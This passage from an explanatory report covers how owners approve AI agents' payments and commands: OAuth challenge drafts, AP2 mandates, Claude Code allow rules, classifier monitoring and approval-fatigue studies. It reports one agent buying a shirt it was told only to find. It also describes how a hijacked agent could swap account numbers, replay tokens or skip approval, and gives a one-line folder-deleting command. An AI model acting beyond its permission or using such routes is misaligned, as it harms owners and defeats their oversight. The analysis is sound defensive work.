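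Treating matching requests as repeats for a longer period prevents more accidental duplicates but blocks more genuine purchases. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the key used to recognize a repeat comes from selected details of the request, and by default a repeat within 24 hours returns the first result. If those details are only the payee and the amount, an owner who deliberately pays the same payee the same amount again within 24 hours will get the first receipt, and the agent will report a payment that never happened. Including the invoice number would separate payments for two invoices, but not two deliberate orders for the same thing.

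CapLease instead uses the owner's confirmation to distinguish a retry from a new authorization. A request that relies on the same confirmation is a retry and gets the same key. A new confirmation creates a new authorization with a new key. An owner who wants two identical payments from the start can approve a budget of 2, which creates two slots with different keys.

This still leaves a way to pay twice. After a lost acknowledgement, the agent might send the owner a new challenge for the same £5,000. ASU merges identical requests while one is waiting for an answer, but here the owner has already answered the first. The owner may assume the first attempt failed and approve again. That counts as a new confirmation, so CapLease would allow the second payment.

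The approval page should therefore warn the owner that they approved an identical payment a few minutes ago and that its outcome is unknown. It could offer one button to check on that payment and another to make a second payment. The warning has to come from the gateway's records, because a hijacked agent could claim that the first payment had failed.

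## A full exchange: how a service demands approval of one operation

A bank may receive payment requests from many agents, including agents built by companies it has never dealt with. It needs a common way to ask for the owner's approval of a £5,000 payment and to recognize the answer. Rosomakho and colleagues propose one in the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge. The bank refuses the payment and returns a signed description of it. To make the payment, the agent must retry with an access token for that operation.

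The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. It is not a standard. The draft dates from June 2026 and expires on 27 December unless its authors renew it. No later version seems to have appeared. The IETF (2026) lists slides on it for the OAuth working group's session of 23 July, but the group does not appear to have adopted it.

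The draft has a lot of competition. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), one participant at a June meeting counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months. A chair of the group wanted to see mailing-list discussion and an intent to deploy before the group spent time on any of them. In *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, DeCock (2026) calls the Transaction Authorization Challenge an early draft but one to watch closely. DeCock follows standards for Duende, a maker of login software that was still considering in August whether to support the format the draft uses to describe an operation.

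### The five parties

| Party | In the example | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The program paying the company's invoices | Requests the payment and carries messages |
| Client | An app on the owner's phone | Takes the challenge to the authorization server and collects the token |
| Protected service | The bank's payment interface | Demands approval and makes the payment |
| Authorization server | The bank's login service | Obtains the approval and issues the token |
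| Approver | The company's owner | Agrees or refuses |

The draft separates the client from the agent because it treats the agent's description of the payment as untrusted. It leaves developers to decide how the two exchange messages.

### The ten steps

1. The agent asks the bank to pay £5,000 to Example Ltd, using its ordinary access token. A header on the request tells the bank that the agent can handle a challenge.
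2. The bank decides that this payment needs an approval of its own.
3. The bank refuses the request and returns a signed challenge that describes the payment.
4. The agent passes the challenge to the client.
5. The client checks the challenge's signature, issuer, expiry time and intended server, then sends it to the authorization server. It may show the payment to the owner first.
6. The authorization server makes its own checks, works out who has to approve, and obtains the owner's approval.
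7. The authorization server issues the client an access token for this payment.
8. The client gives the token to the agent.
9. The agent sends the payment request again, this time with the new token.
10. The bank checks the token against the challenge and the request, then makes the payment.

The exchange starts like the one in RFC 9470, but the new token carries the terms of the payment, whereas the token in RFC 9470 would show only that the owner had logged in again.

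The owner may take several minutes on step 6, so the authorization server doesn't keep the connection open. It gives the client a reference number, which confirms only that the server has accepted the challenge for processing. The client then checks for the result every five seconds, unless the server sets a different interval. The server returns "pending" until the owner decides or the request expires.

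If the owner declines the payment in step 5, the client must not forward the challenge to the authorization server. The draft requires this partly for privacy, because a challenge can reveal sensitive details to that server.

### What the challenge contains

This version of the draft's sample has shorter identifiers and adds the supplier's account number:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://payments.bank.example",
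  "aud": "https://login.bank.example",
  "iat": 1710000000,
  "exp": 1710000300,
  "jti": "challenge-81",
  "txn": "payment-97",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "payment",
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "instructedAmount": {"currency": "GBP", "amount": "5000.00"},
    "creditorName": "Example Ltd",
    "creditorAccount": "12345678"
  }],
  "reason": "Approval is required before initiating this payment."
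}
```

| Field | Meaning | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer, which is the service that wrote the challenge | The new token normally works only at this service |
| `aud` | The authorization server that should handle the challenge | The bank accepts a token only from the server it chose |
| `iat`, `exp` | The times of issue and expiry, here five minutes apart | Nobody can get approval for an old challenge |
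| `jti` | A unique identifier for this challenge | It distinguishes two challenges with the same terms |
| `txn` | An identifier for the transaction | The token must carry the same value, which ties it to the challenge |
| `authorization_details` | The terms of the operation | The approver agrees to these terms, and the token carries them |
| `reason` | An explanation in ordinary language | The approver can see why the service is asking |

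The bank can also add an `act` field that identifies the agent behind the request. The authorization server must then consider the agent's identity and tie the token to it, so that a different agent can't use the approval.

### Why the bank writes the challenge and the agent carries it

The bank knows which payment it is about to make, and a hijacked agent cannot control how the bank describes it. The bank signs the description with a private key and publishes the matching public key. The client and the authorization server can therefore detect any change to the description, but neither can forge a challenge from the bank.

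It is convenient to have the agent carry the challenge because it is already in contact with both the bank and the client. No agent that passes the challenge along may reword it. If an agent loses or alters the challenge, the payment doesn't happen.

A hijacked agent can still ask the bank to pay account 87654321 and relay the genuine challenge to the owner. It can claim that the payment is for the usual invoice, but it can't remove the account number from the challenge. The owner's protection then depends on the trusted display showing that number and on the owner noticing it.

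The authorization server may narrow the terms but must not widen them. If an agent asks for ten customer files and the approver agrees to release three, the server can issue a token for those three. If the server could add an eleventh file, the service's description would no longer limit what the approval allows.

The resulting token must have a limited lifetime (120 seconds in the draft's example), so a thief would have little time to use it. It is also valid only for the operation it describes, so the agent can't use it to read statements or pay someone else. The bank has to enforce this by comparing the token's terms with the request. According to the draft, a service that skips this comparison would let a token for one operation authorize another.

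The draft uses an ordinary OAuth access token instead of defining a new kind of credential, so a service can keep its existing software for checking and protecting tokens.

### When someone else has to approve

An employee's agent might request the £5,000 payment when only the company's owner may approve it. Asking the employee to log in again wouldn't help, because the employee lacks the authority. In the draft, the authorization server chooses the approver according to its own policy and may choose someone other than the person the agent works for.

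The draft describes two such situations. An agent acting for one person may request a resource that belongs to another, such as a colleague's document. Or the organization may have to agree, for example before someone releases new software to customers or sends data outside the company. The approver may then be an administrator or a manager.

The approver may also be an automated policy. The authorization server can issue a token immediately if its rules require no further interaction, and the token doesn't have to identify the approver. The bank learns that a server it trusts has authorized this payment, but not whether a person looked at it. If the bank needs a human decision, it has to agree on that with the server's operator or require an extra field in the token.

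### Ways to comply and still fail

The draft only recommends some of the protections the owner would want, marking them "SHOULD", and leaves others to the developer.

Single use is recommended for operations that are high impact or that have a further effect when repeated, such as payments. A bank that ignored this recommendation would accept the same token until the token expired. In 120 seconds, a faulty agent sending one request per second could pay Example Ltd 120 times, for a total of £600,000, and each payment would match the approved terms.

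A bank that does enforce single use must keep enough state to detect reuse of "the access token or transaction identifier". The choice between the two matters if a network fault causes the client to submit the same challenge twice. The draft says in general terms that implementations need to prevent replay, but its minimum checks for the authorization server don't include whether the server has seen the challenge before. A server that makes only those checks could issue two tokens after one approval. If the bank records only the tokens it has accepted, the second token looks new and the bank pays again, which is semantic replay.

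Both tokens carry the same transaction identifier, so the bank should record that identifier instead. The bank should also check and update the record in one indivisible step, which the draft doesn't mention. The identifier could also serve as an idempotency key if an acknowledgement gets lost.

Binding has a similar weakness. The authorization server must check that the challenge describes the operation "sufficiently", but the draft doesn't define this or require a digest of the original request. The draft's sample gives the amount and the payee's name. If the bank's interface also took an account number, a hijacked agent could get approval for £5,000 to Example Ltd, then change the account number at step 9, and the token would still cover the request. The bank can prevent this by listing the account in the challenge. The draft also allows extra fields that tie the challenge to the original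 request, so a bank could include a digest.

The display rule is looser still. The authorization server "SHOULD" give the approver enough information to understand the operation. A screen that reads "Pay £5,000 to Example Ltd" arguably does so, but the owner couldn't tell from it that the account is wrong.

The bank also builds its description from the agent's request, so it can end up signing an attacker's words, such as a payment reference that reads "Verified by accounts department". The display still has to mark which values came from the agent.

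The draft also says little about how the approver answers. The authorization server may supply a web page for this, and an agent that controls the owner's logged-in browser might be able to open that page and click "approve". The draft describes itself as complementary to step-up authentication, and a bank should use both for large payments, preferably with a passkey on a device the agent can't control.

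The bank must not send a challenge unless the request includes the header from step 1 or the bank knows by some other means that the client supports the mechanism. The draft doesn't say what the bank should do with a sensitive request that lacks the header. The safe response is to refuse it. If the bank instead treated the agent as an older program and let the payment through, a hijacked agent could avoid the approval by omitting the header.

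All of these failures can happen even if the cryptography is sound. A bank could avoid them all while following the draft, but a customer can't assume it has done so just because it "supports the Transaction Authorization Challenge".

### Confirmation inside the agent's software

Many agents already ask for confirmation in their own software, but the bank can't see whether the owner gave it. The bank receives the same request with the same token whether the owner clicked "allow" or a bug skipped the question. DeCock gives the example of an agent that already has an access token and is about to make a $5,000 wire transfer. OAuth as it stands would not stop the transfer.

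The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, which requires the authorization server to back any such confirmation, has advanced further in the IETF than the Transaction Authorization Challenge. By September 2026, the WIMSE working group, which works on software identity, had adopted the draft and replaced it with a version under the group's own name.

Local confirmation is still useful because many actions, such as a coding agent deleting a folder on the owner's computer, involve no outside service that could issue a challenge. The agent's software also has the owner's original request, so it can require confirmation for a payment that looks routine to the bank but is unrelated to the task.

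With both checks in place, the owner may have to approve the same payment twice. The agent's software could safely skip its own approval request only if the bank were certain to make one. If the software skipped its request and the bank's threshold were £10,000, nobody would ask the owner about the £5,000 payment.

### Two drafts that start from the agent's request

Two other drafts from March 2026 attach a user's consent to an agent's request for a token. In both, the process starts before the agent asks the service to do anything.

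Parecki, Campbell and Liu (2026), in *JWT Authorization Grant Interaction Response*, deal with agents that get tokens without showing the user an approval page. Such an agent presents a signed statement, for example one from the company's login provider that identifies the user. The draft lets the authorization server interrupt this process:

1. The agent asks for a token.
2. The server replies that it needs the user and supplies a link.
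3. The user opens the link and approves the request on the server's page.
4. The agent repeats its original request and receives the token.

This is simple to add to existing systems, and the user answers on the server's page instead of the agent's. But the server has only the information in the token request, which might be a general permission to make payments. The draft doesn't specify what the page must show or require that the token be limited to one operation. The bank receives an ordinary token that doesn't show whether anyone approved this particular payment. The draft was due to expire on 26 September 2026.

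Liu, Zhu and Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Operation Authorization*, have the agent propose a rule for what it may do. In their example, a user asks an agent to add "something cheap" to a shopping cart on the night of 11 November. The agent takes "cheap" to mean up to $50 and writes a rule that the authorization server can enforce:

```
allow { input.transaction.amount <= 50.0 }
```

The server describes the proposal to the user on its own page. If the user agrees, the server issues a token that refers to the rule and contains a record, signed by the server, of the text shown, the user's click and the time. If the user later complains that the agent misunderstood the word "cheap", an auditor can see that the server showed a limit of $50 before the user agreed.

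The Transaction Authorization Challenge has no such record, but the text in a record may not match the rule the server enforces. In this example, the user reads about adding items to a cart during a promotion, while the rule checks only the amount, so it would also allow a purchase. A real rule could be more precise, but the draft doesn't specify how the server should turn a rule into the sentence the user reads.

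The token also permits more than one action, because the rule sets no limit on the number of transactions and the sample token is valid for about thirteen and a half hours. Liu and colleagues trust the agent's software and distrust only the language model, so they assume a weaker attacker than one who controls the machine. Their draft expired on 17 September 2026.

| Form of approval | Who can check it | What it proves |
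|---|---|---|
| Confirmation in the agent's software | The agent's software | The software recorded a "yes" |
| Parecki and colleagues | The authorization server | The user completed the approval page before the server issued the token |
| Liu and colleagues | The service and later auditors | According to the authorization server, the user saw a certain text and agreed |
| Rosomakho and colleagues | The service | The authorization server approved this operation on terms that the service wrote or on narrower ones |

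In the last three rows, the proof is only as trustworthy as the authorization server, because someone who took over that server could issue tokens without anyone's approval. With a gateway like ASU, the owner's passkey signs the digest of the payment, which gives an auditor evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the server.

For the £5,000 invoice, the Transaction Authorization Challenge fits best of the three drafts, because the bank gets proof that the user approved one payment, which the bank itself described. A signed record of what the user was shown would be worth adding. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Zhu, Krishnan and colleagues, July 2026) proposes combining this kind of consent evidence with other OAuth extensions, including rules that authorize a class of actions.

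## Standing permission: approving a class of actions in advance

Standing permission lets a user approve a class of actions in advance. The agent can then take any action in that class without a fresh confirmation, even while the user is asleep. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an agent buying two concert tickets close to the stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The tickets might sell out if the agent had to wake the user first.

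The drawback is that nobody looks at the individual purchase. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that standing permission moves human judgment from each action to the time when permission is granted. Someone approving the £5,000 payment to Example Ltd can notice a wrong account number, whereas someone giving standing permission has to rule out such errors in advance.

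### What a standing permission has to fix

An approval for one action fixes every detail. A standing permission should start the same way and leave open only the details the owner chooses, each within a stated limit. If the owner lets the price vary up to £40, the shop, the product and the delivery address stay fixed. If everything were instead allowed unless a rule forbade it, the agent could choose any detail the owner forgot to restrict.

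Repeated use also calls for a maximum number of uses, a maximum total, an expiry time and a way to revoke the permission.

Suppose the owner lets the agent buy office paper for a week. It may make up to three purchases from one shop, choosing between two named products, at no more than £40 each and £100 altogether, with delivery to the office. A gateway enforcing this would decide as follows:

| Day | The agent's request | Decision | Used so far |
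|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Paper for £38 | Allow | 1 purchase, £38 |
| Tuesday | Paper for £42 | Refuse, over £40 | 1 purchase, £38 |
| Wednesday | Paper for £38, sent to another address | Refuse, the address is fixed | 1 purchase, £38 |
| Thursday | Paper for £36 | Allow | 2 purchases, £74 |
| Friday | Paper for £30 | Refuse, the total would be £104 | 2 purchases, £74 |
| Saturday | Paper for £25 | Allow | 3 purchases, £99 |
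| Sunday | Paper for £1 | Refuse, no purchases left | 3 purchases, £99 |

After a refusal, the agent can still send the owner a confirmation challenge for that one purchase. The owner can therefore set tight limits and still approve Tuesday's paper, which is only £2 over the limit.

As with a single approval, the gateway has to check and update its record in one indivisible step. It also has to count a retry of the same purchase only once, to prevent semantic replay.

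Revocation works only if it reaches whoever checks the permission. Telling a hijacked agent to discard the permission does not help, because the agent can keep a copy. Expiry is more dependable because it needs no message, and it protects owners who forget what they have approved. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway, using access that the user may have approved weeks earlier. The shop receives a valid token but not the instruction, which stays with the company that runs the agent.

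### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts the user's permission into signed documents called mandates, which shops and payment companies can check. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two types. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop, while a payment mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the payment companies. Older articles describe "intent" and "cart" mandates, which belong to version 0.1, according to the documentation for FARIGATE, a program that checks mandates.

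Each mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on future purchases, while a closed one authorizes a single finished purchase. For paper bought overnight, the process would be:

1. The agent turns the owner's request into limits, including a list of acceptable product codes.
2. A "trusted surface", an approval screen that no language model controls, shows the limits to the owner. The owner approves them with a fingerprint, for example, and the trusted surface signs the open mandates. These name the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key.
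3. At 3 a.m., the agent fills a basket. The shop returns a signed checkout listing the goods and the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates that contain a digest of this checkout.
5. The credential provider, such as the owner's digital wallet, compares the open and closed payment mandates. If the payment is within the limits, it releases a payment token for this purchase.
6. The shop checks that the digest matches its latest version of the basket and that the products are on the owner's list. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. Both then issue signed receipts.

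An owner who is present does not need open mandates. They see the finished basket and approve closed mandates for it, which is a confirmation challenge with exact terms.

| | Owner present | Owner absent |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner approves | This basket at this price | Limits on future baskets |
| Who signs for the final purchase | The owner, through the trusted surface | The agent |
| What the shop checks | The approval covers this basket | The agent's signature covers this basket, and the basket is within the owner's limits |

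Under one of AP2's two trust models, the company that provides the agent shows the approval screen and signs with its own key instead of the user's. The user then doesn't need a digital credential, but the shop has to trust that the company asked for the user's approval. In a dispute between the user and the company, the signature would show only that the company recorded an approval.

A shop can always require the user's confirmation, and it must reject any mandate containing a type of limit it doesn't recognize. It can return an error that brings the user back to approve the finished basket, so an unfamiliar limit interrupts the purchase instead of letting it go through unchecked.

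### Writing the paper permission as a mandate

AP2's standard payment limits cover most of the owner's terms. With the names and dates filled in, they would look like this:

```json
"constraints": [
  {"type": "payment.allowed_payees",
   "allowed": [{"id": "shop-1", "name": "Paper Shop"}]},
  {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "GBP", "max": 4000},
  {"type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
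   "frequency": "ON_DEMAND", "max_occurrences": 3},
  {"type": "payment.budget", "currency": "GBP", "max": 100.00},
  {"type": "payment.execution_date",
   "not_before": "2026-12-07T00:00:00Z",
   "not_after": "2026-12-13T23:59:59Z"}
]
```

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limit on each payment as a whole number of pence or cents, so 4000 means £40, but the example beside the definition is 100.50. It gives no unit for the total budget. If a shop's software and a wallet's software assume different units, a limit could be wrong by a factor of 100. The rule for `max_occurrences` also doesn't make clear whether the count includes the payment under review, so a limit of three could be read as allowing a fourth payment.

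The checkout mandate is a worse fit. Its list of items has to match a single basket, and AP2 doesn't yet support splitting the list across several. Agents also must not present an open mandate again unless the shop or payment company rejected the previous attempt, which seems to conflict with using one payment mandate for three purchases. The owner could instead sign three pairs of mandates in one sitting, each pair for one purchase of up to £40. But AP2 applies a budget to each payment mandate separately, so the three pairs would allow £120 in total instead of £100.

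Version 0.2 also has no standard limit on the delivery address, so a hijacked agent could buy the right paper from the right shop and have it sent to an attacker. A developer can define a new kind of limit for addresses, but any shop that doesn't recognize it would have to refuse the mandate.

These gaps arise because, by default, an AP2 open mandate restricts only the terms it mentions. The agent drafts the mandate, so a hijacked agent could leave out the budget. The trusted surface should therefore show missing limits as prominently as present ones, with a line such as "No limit on total spending".

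AP2's support for revocation is also weak. It recommends that the agent's software let users manage active mandates, but its verification steps don't mention checking whether the user has cancelled one. It recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish the task, and the open mandates in its examples last an hour.

### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google developed a related framework called Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance (an industry body for authentication standards), says AP2 standardizes how people and companies define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardizes the evidence that the user gave it.

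The evidence comes in layers of signed data. Legal Context Protocol, which summarizes the framework, describes three:

- **Identity:** a credential, signed by its issuer, that links the user to a payment method such as a card. It lasts about a year.
- **Intent:** the purchase or the limits that the user approved, signed by the user.
- **Action:** the final purchase, signed by the agent. This layer exists only when the user is absent.

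Verifiable Intent has two modes, "immediate" and "autonomous". In immediate mode, the user confirms the final values and the agent only forwards the approval, as with "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99". In autonomous mode, the agent chooses the products and signs for them with a key named in the user's approval, as with "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". According to Legal Context Protocol, the user's approval lasts about 15 minutes in immediate mode and between 24 hours and 30 days in autonomous mode. A stolen or outdated permission can do more damage over the longer period, so the other limits matter more.

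The FIDO Alliance explains that each company receives only the data it needs. A shop can verify that the user authorized the purchase without seeing the whole record. When the user is absent, the shop should have enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*.

The framework's limits cover shops, products, payees, amounts, budgets and repeat purchases. An Internet-Draft on the IETF's site would add limits on the environment in which the agent acts. These are useful because circumstances can change during a long permission. In the earlier example, a company blocked a vendor after approving its invoice, which is more likely to happen over 30 days than over 15 minutes.

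Neither framework settles who pays when something goes wrong. Luitel notes that AP2's records can show what limits the user approved, but AP2 doesn't decide who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

Both frameworks may change. Google and Mastercard contributed them to the FIDO Alliance, whose payments working group will review and develop them further, as PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reported in April 2026.

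### Replay and context binding

A signature and an expiry date alone don't stop someone from using a mandate twice or in the wrong place. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026) examines this problem in AP2 before version 0.2. The researchers work at eBay and tested simulated agents against a mock shop, without real payments.

Their baseline checked only the mandate's signature and expiry date, which they took to be what the specification required. They added two checks:

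- **Context binding.** The mandate contains a digest of the task, the agent, the shop and the permitted scope, which has to match the actual request.
- **Single use.** Each mandate contains a nonce, which the verifier accepts only once.

They then tried to use a mandate again in the same context, reuse it in a different one, and redirect it to a context it wasn't meant for:

| Checks in use | Same context | Different context |
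|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry | Attacks succeeded | Attacks succeeded |
| With single use added | Stopped | Attacks succeeded |
| With context binding added | Attacks succeeded | Stopped |
| With both added | Stopped | Stopped |

The baseline stopped 0% of the attacks and the full verifier stopped 100%, with no false alarms in a test of 5,000. Verification took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second. These rates are weak evidence of how often real payments go wrong, because the baseline could not detect these attacks and the added checks target exactly them. The useful finding is that the two checks cover different attacks, so a payment system needs both.

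Version 0.2 provides most of the context binding. A closed mandate contains the digest of one checkout and names the payee, and an open mandate works only with one agent's key.

Single use is still weaker, because AP2 makes the agent responsible for not signing overlapping purchases under one open mandate, while payment companies "MAY" reject them. Yet AP2's threat model treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 suggests having ordinary code check each purchase before the agent's key signs it, which helps if the attacker controls only the language model. Payment companies should still keep their own count of purchases, since an attacker who takes over the agent's machine could bypass that code.

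A standing permission also requires the verifier to keep records for longer than Lan and colleagues' verifier does. Theirs discards each nonce after 60 seconds, which is safe because it also rejects mandates older than that. For a week's permission to buy paper, the verifier has to store the count and total of purchases for the whole week.

### Rules that allow almost anything

Coding agents have a simpler form of standing permission. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can write an "allow rule" that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how people were using these rules in June 2026:

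- 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands.
- 5% allowed any shell command.
- A further 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as `Bash(python:*)`.

The last rule looks limited because it names one program, but Python can do almost anything the user can. This command fits the rule and deletes a folder of customer records:

```
python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('customers')"
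```

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule had given the agent almost unlimited permission. If they are shares of users with a rule, about half of those users had done so, which is 24% of all active users. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

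With such a rule, the confirmation challenge still exists in the software but rarely appears. AWS advises against any permission that covers a whole type of operation without restricting its details, because such a permission in effect removes human oversight of those operations.

Narrow rules can also allow more than they appear to. A rule that allows only the command for running a project's tests has the same weakness as the approval of cleanup.sh if the agent can edit the test files.

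Anthropic has partly closed this gap. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions, and the software suspends permission rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because commands allowed by those rules would otherwise skip the review. But the rules stay in the user's settings and apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

### Many small actions

An owner who lets an agent spend up to £40 at a time without asking could lose more than the £40 they might expect if there is no limit on the number of purchases. A hijacked agent making one £40 purchase a minute could spend £5,000 in just over two hours. Each of the 125 purchases would be within the limit, though the owner would never have approved them all together.

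The same problem can arise when no money is involved. A support agent may need to read one customer's record to answer a question, but an agent that reads 50,000 records one at a time has copied the database. A rule applied to each action separately can't detect this, because no single action is wrong.

An agent can't get around a cumulative limit by splitting a large purchase into small ones, because the gateway adds each new purchase to the total of the earlier ones before deciding whether to allow it.

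The hard part is keeping track of the total. In the Internet-Draft *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) points out that a signed token alone can't enforce a budget shared by several copies of a service. If two copies each read that the agent has spent £74 of its £100, both might approve another £26. Schrock proposes first reserving part of the budget. For the order of paper, a gateway could subtract £26 before sending the order, keep it subtracted if the outcome is unknown, and return it only after the shop confirms that the order failed.

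The agent can also overspend if the mandate allows it to use either of two cards handled by different payment companies. Each company might enforce the £100 limit correctly, but the agent could still spend £200 in total. The owner can avoid this by allowing only one card, which AP2 supports, or by having one service track total spending across both cards.

Changing a limit can also accidentally reset the spending counted against it. According to the API documentation of Dakota, a payments platform, users once had to cancel a mandate and create a new one to change a limit, which "silently gave the agent a fresh budget". Dakota now carries the spending forward. If an agent has spent 9,000 of a monthly limit of 10,000 and the user raises the limit to 20,000, the agent has 11,000 left.

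Limits that renew on a fixed date have a similar weakness. If the limit is £100 per calendar week, an agent can spend £100 late on Sunday and another £100 early on Monday. Checking each purchase against the total spent over the previous seven days prevents this. An owner who grants ten separate permissions of £100 also needs a limit across all of them, or the agent can spend £1,000.

A cumulative limit applies equally to good and bad purchases, so a hijacked agent can still spend up to the limit. The owner should set it at an amount they could afford to lose. Some actions, such as deleting a company's only backup, have no safe limit because doing them even once causes all the damage.

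## How repeated requests wear down attention

An owner who doesn't want to risk giving an agent standing permission can have it ask before every action. But the requests may then come so often that the owner stops reading them, a problem called approval fatigue.

People respond less strongly to something they see repeatedly, an effect called habituation. An owner who has approved fifty harmless payments may press "approve" on the fifty-first before reading it.

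Requests also interrupt other work. To answer one properly, the owner has to stop, recall what the agent was doing and decide whether the action fits. Pressing "approve" is the quickest way to get back to work. Anthropic reports that teams using Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews requests for them, ship about 25% more code changes. Fewer interruptions may explain part of this, though the teams that switched may differ from those that didn't.

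Some requests are too technical for a person to judge, even after reading them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the file contains.

Time pressure can also affect how closely people check an agent. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) identified it as one factor in *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115.

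Habituation is the only one of these causes that depends on repetition. The others can make a person approve even the first request without checking it, so a low rate of catching bad requests isn't proof of fatigue.

### Security warnings before AI agents

Researchers studied the same problem in browsers and operating systems long before agents existed. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which people did a banking task while increasingly alarming signs, including browser warnings, suggested that it was unsafe. Two thirds of those playing a role ignored every sign, compared with one third of those using their own passwords.

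Brain scans show that people habituate to security warnings. According to *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), activity in the brain's visual processing center falls as a person sees warnings repeatedly, and attention recovers after a period without them.

Attention also drops quickly. In *Replication*, Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated an experiment in which people clicked "yes" on a series of dialogs until one told them to click "no". After a single routine dialog, 28% followed the new instruction the first time it appeared. After twenty, only 15% did. The median time spent on the last routine dialog was 9.3 seconds when there was one and 2.0 seconds when there were twenty.

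### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

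Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier, the model that decides whether to block an action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), and its rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
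| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command and either could stop it, the testers would have refused six commands beyond the 937 that the classifier refused, and 110 dangerous commands would still have run.

The 13.6% is hard to apply to ordinary use, partly because the testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. In Busse and colleagues' main experiment, with 1,236 people, some participants could earn a bonus of up to 50 cents and lost all of it if they accepted a message from an unknown sender. Having this money at stake cut the share of wrong answers by 12 to 14 percentage points. Developers protecting their own work would probably also do better than Anthropic's testers.

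The testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful in general. Anthropic sensibly didn't tell them which behavior it was measuring, since people who expect a particular test will look for it.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it used the results to justify making auto mode the default. Its announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands. It also doesn't give the number of harmless commands the classifier blocked in this test, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

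The decline during a session is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts might have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Fatigue within the session could explain the later drop of about 12 percentage points in the share they caught, but not why they caught so few to begin with. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work, failed to understand the commands, or assumed that a test environment was safe.

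These doubts are unlikely to explain the full gap of 75 percentage points between the testers and the classifier. The study is good evidence that people review a long stream of coding commands poorly.

No published trial seems to have tested rare, exact, high-stakes confirmations with an AI agent. Suppose the owner gets one request a month, on a phone, to pay £5,000 of the company's money to an account number shown in full. The owner has had little chance to become habituated, can understand the request and has something to lose. The closest tests are older experiments with bank transfers. In one of them, 21% of attacks succeeded, while Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, but the tasks are too different to compare directly. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

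### Approval rates and rejection rates

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through without reading, which may be true, but an approval rate alone can't show whether they read the prompts.

Suppose 3 in every 100 requests deserve refusal. A careful user who refuses exactly those three has the same 97% approval rate as a user who refuses three at random, which will usually let all three bad ones through.

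The 39% doesn't measure care either. People may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, and plans may deserve rejection more often than commands do. The figure suggests that users will push back when they have an opinion about the question. To measure care, researchers need requests with a known right answer, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test.

Other figures show more directly that people avoid being asked. About 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Many users had also written broad allow rules.

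Salerno and colleagues advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If an agent's software inferred from the 97% that its user was happy to allow such commands, it could treat approvals given out of habit and fatigue as standing permission.

### Requests that people can judge

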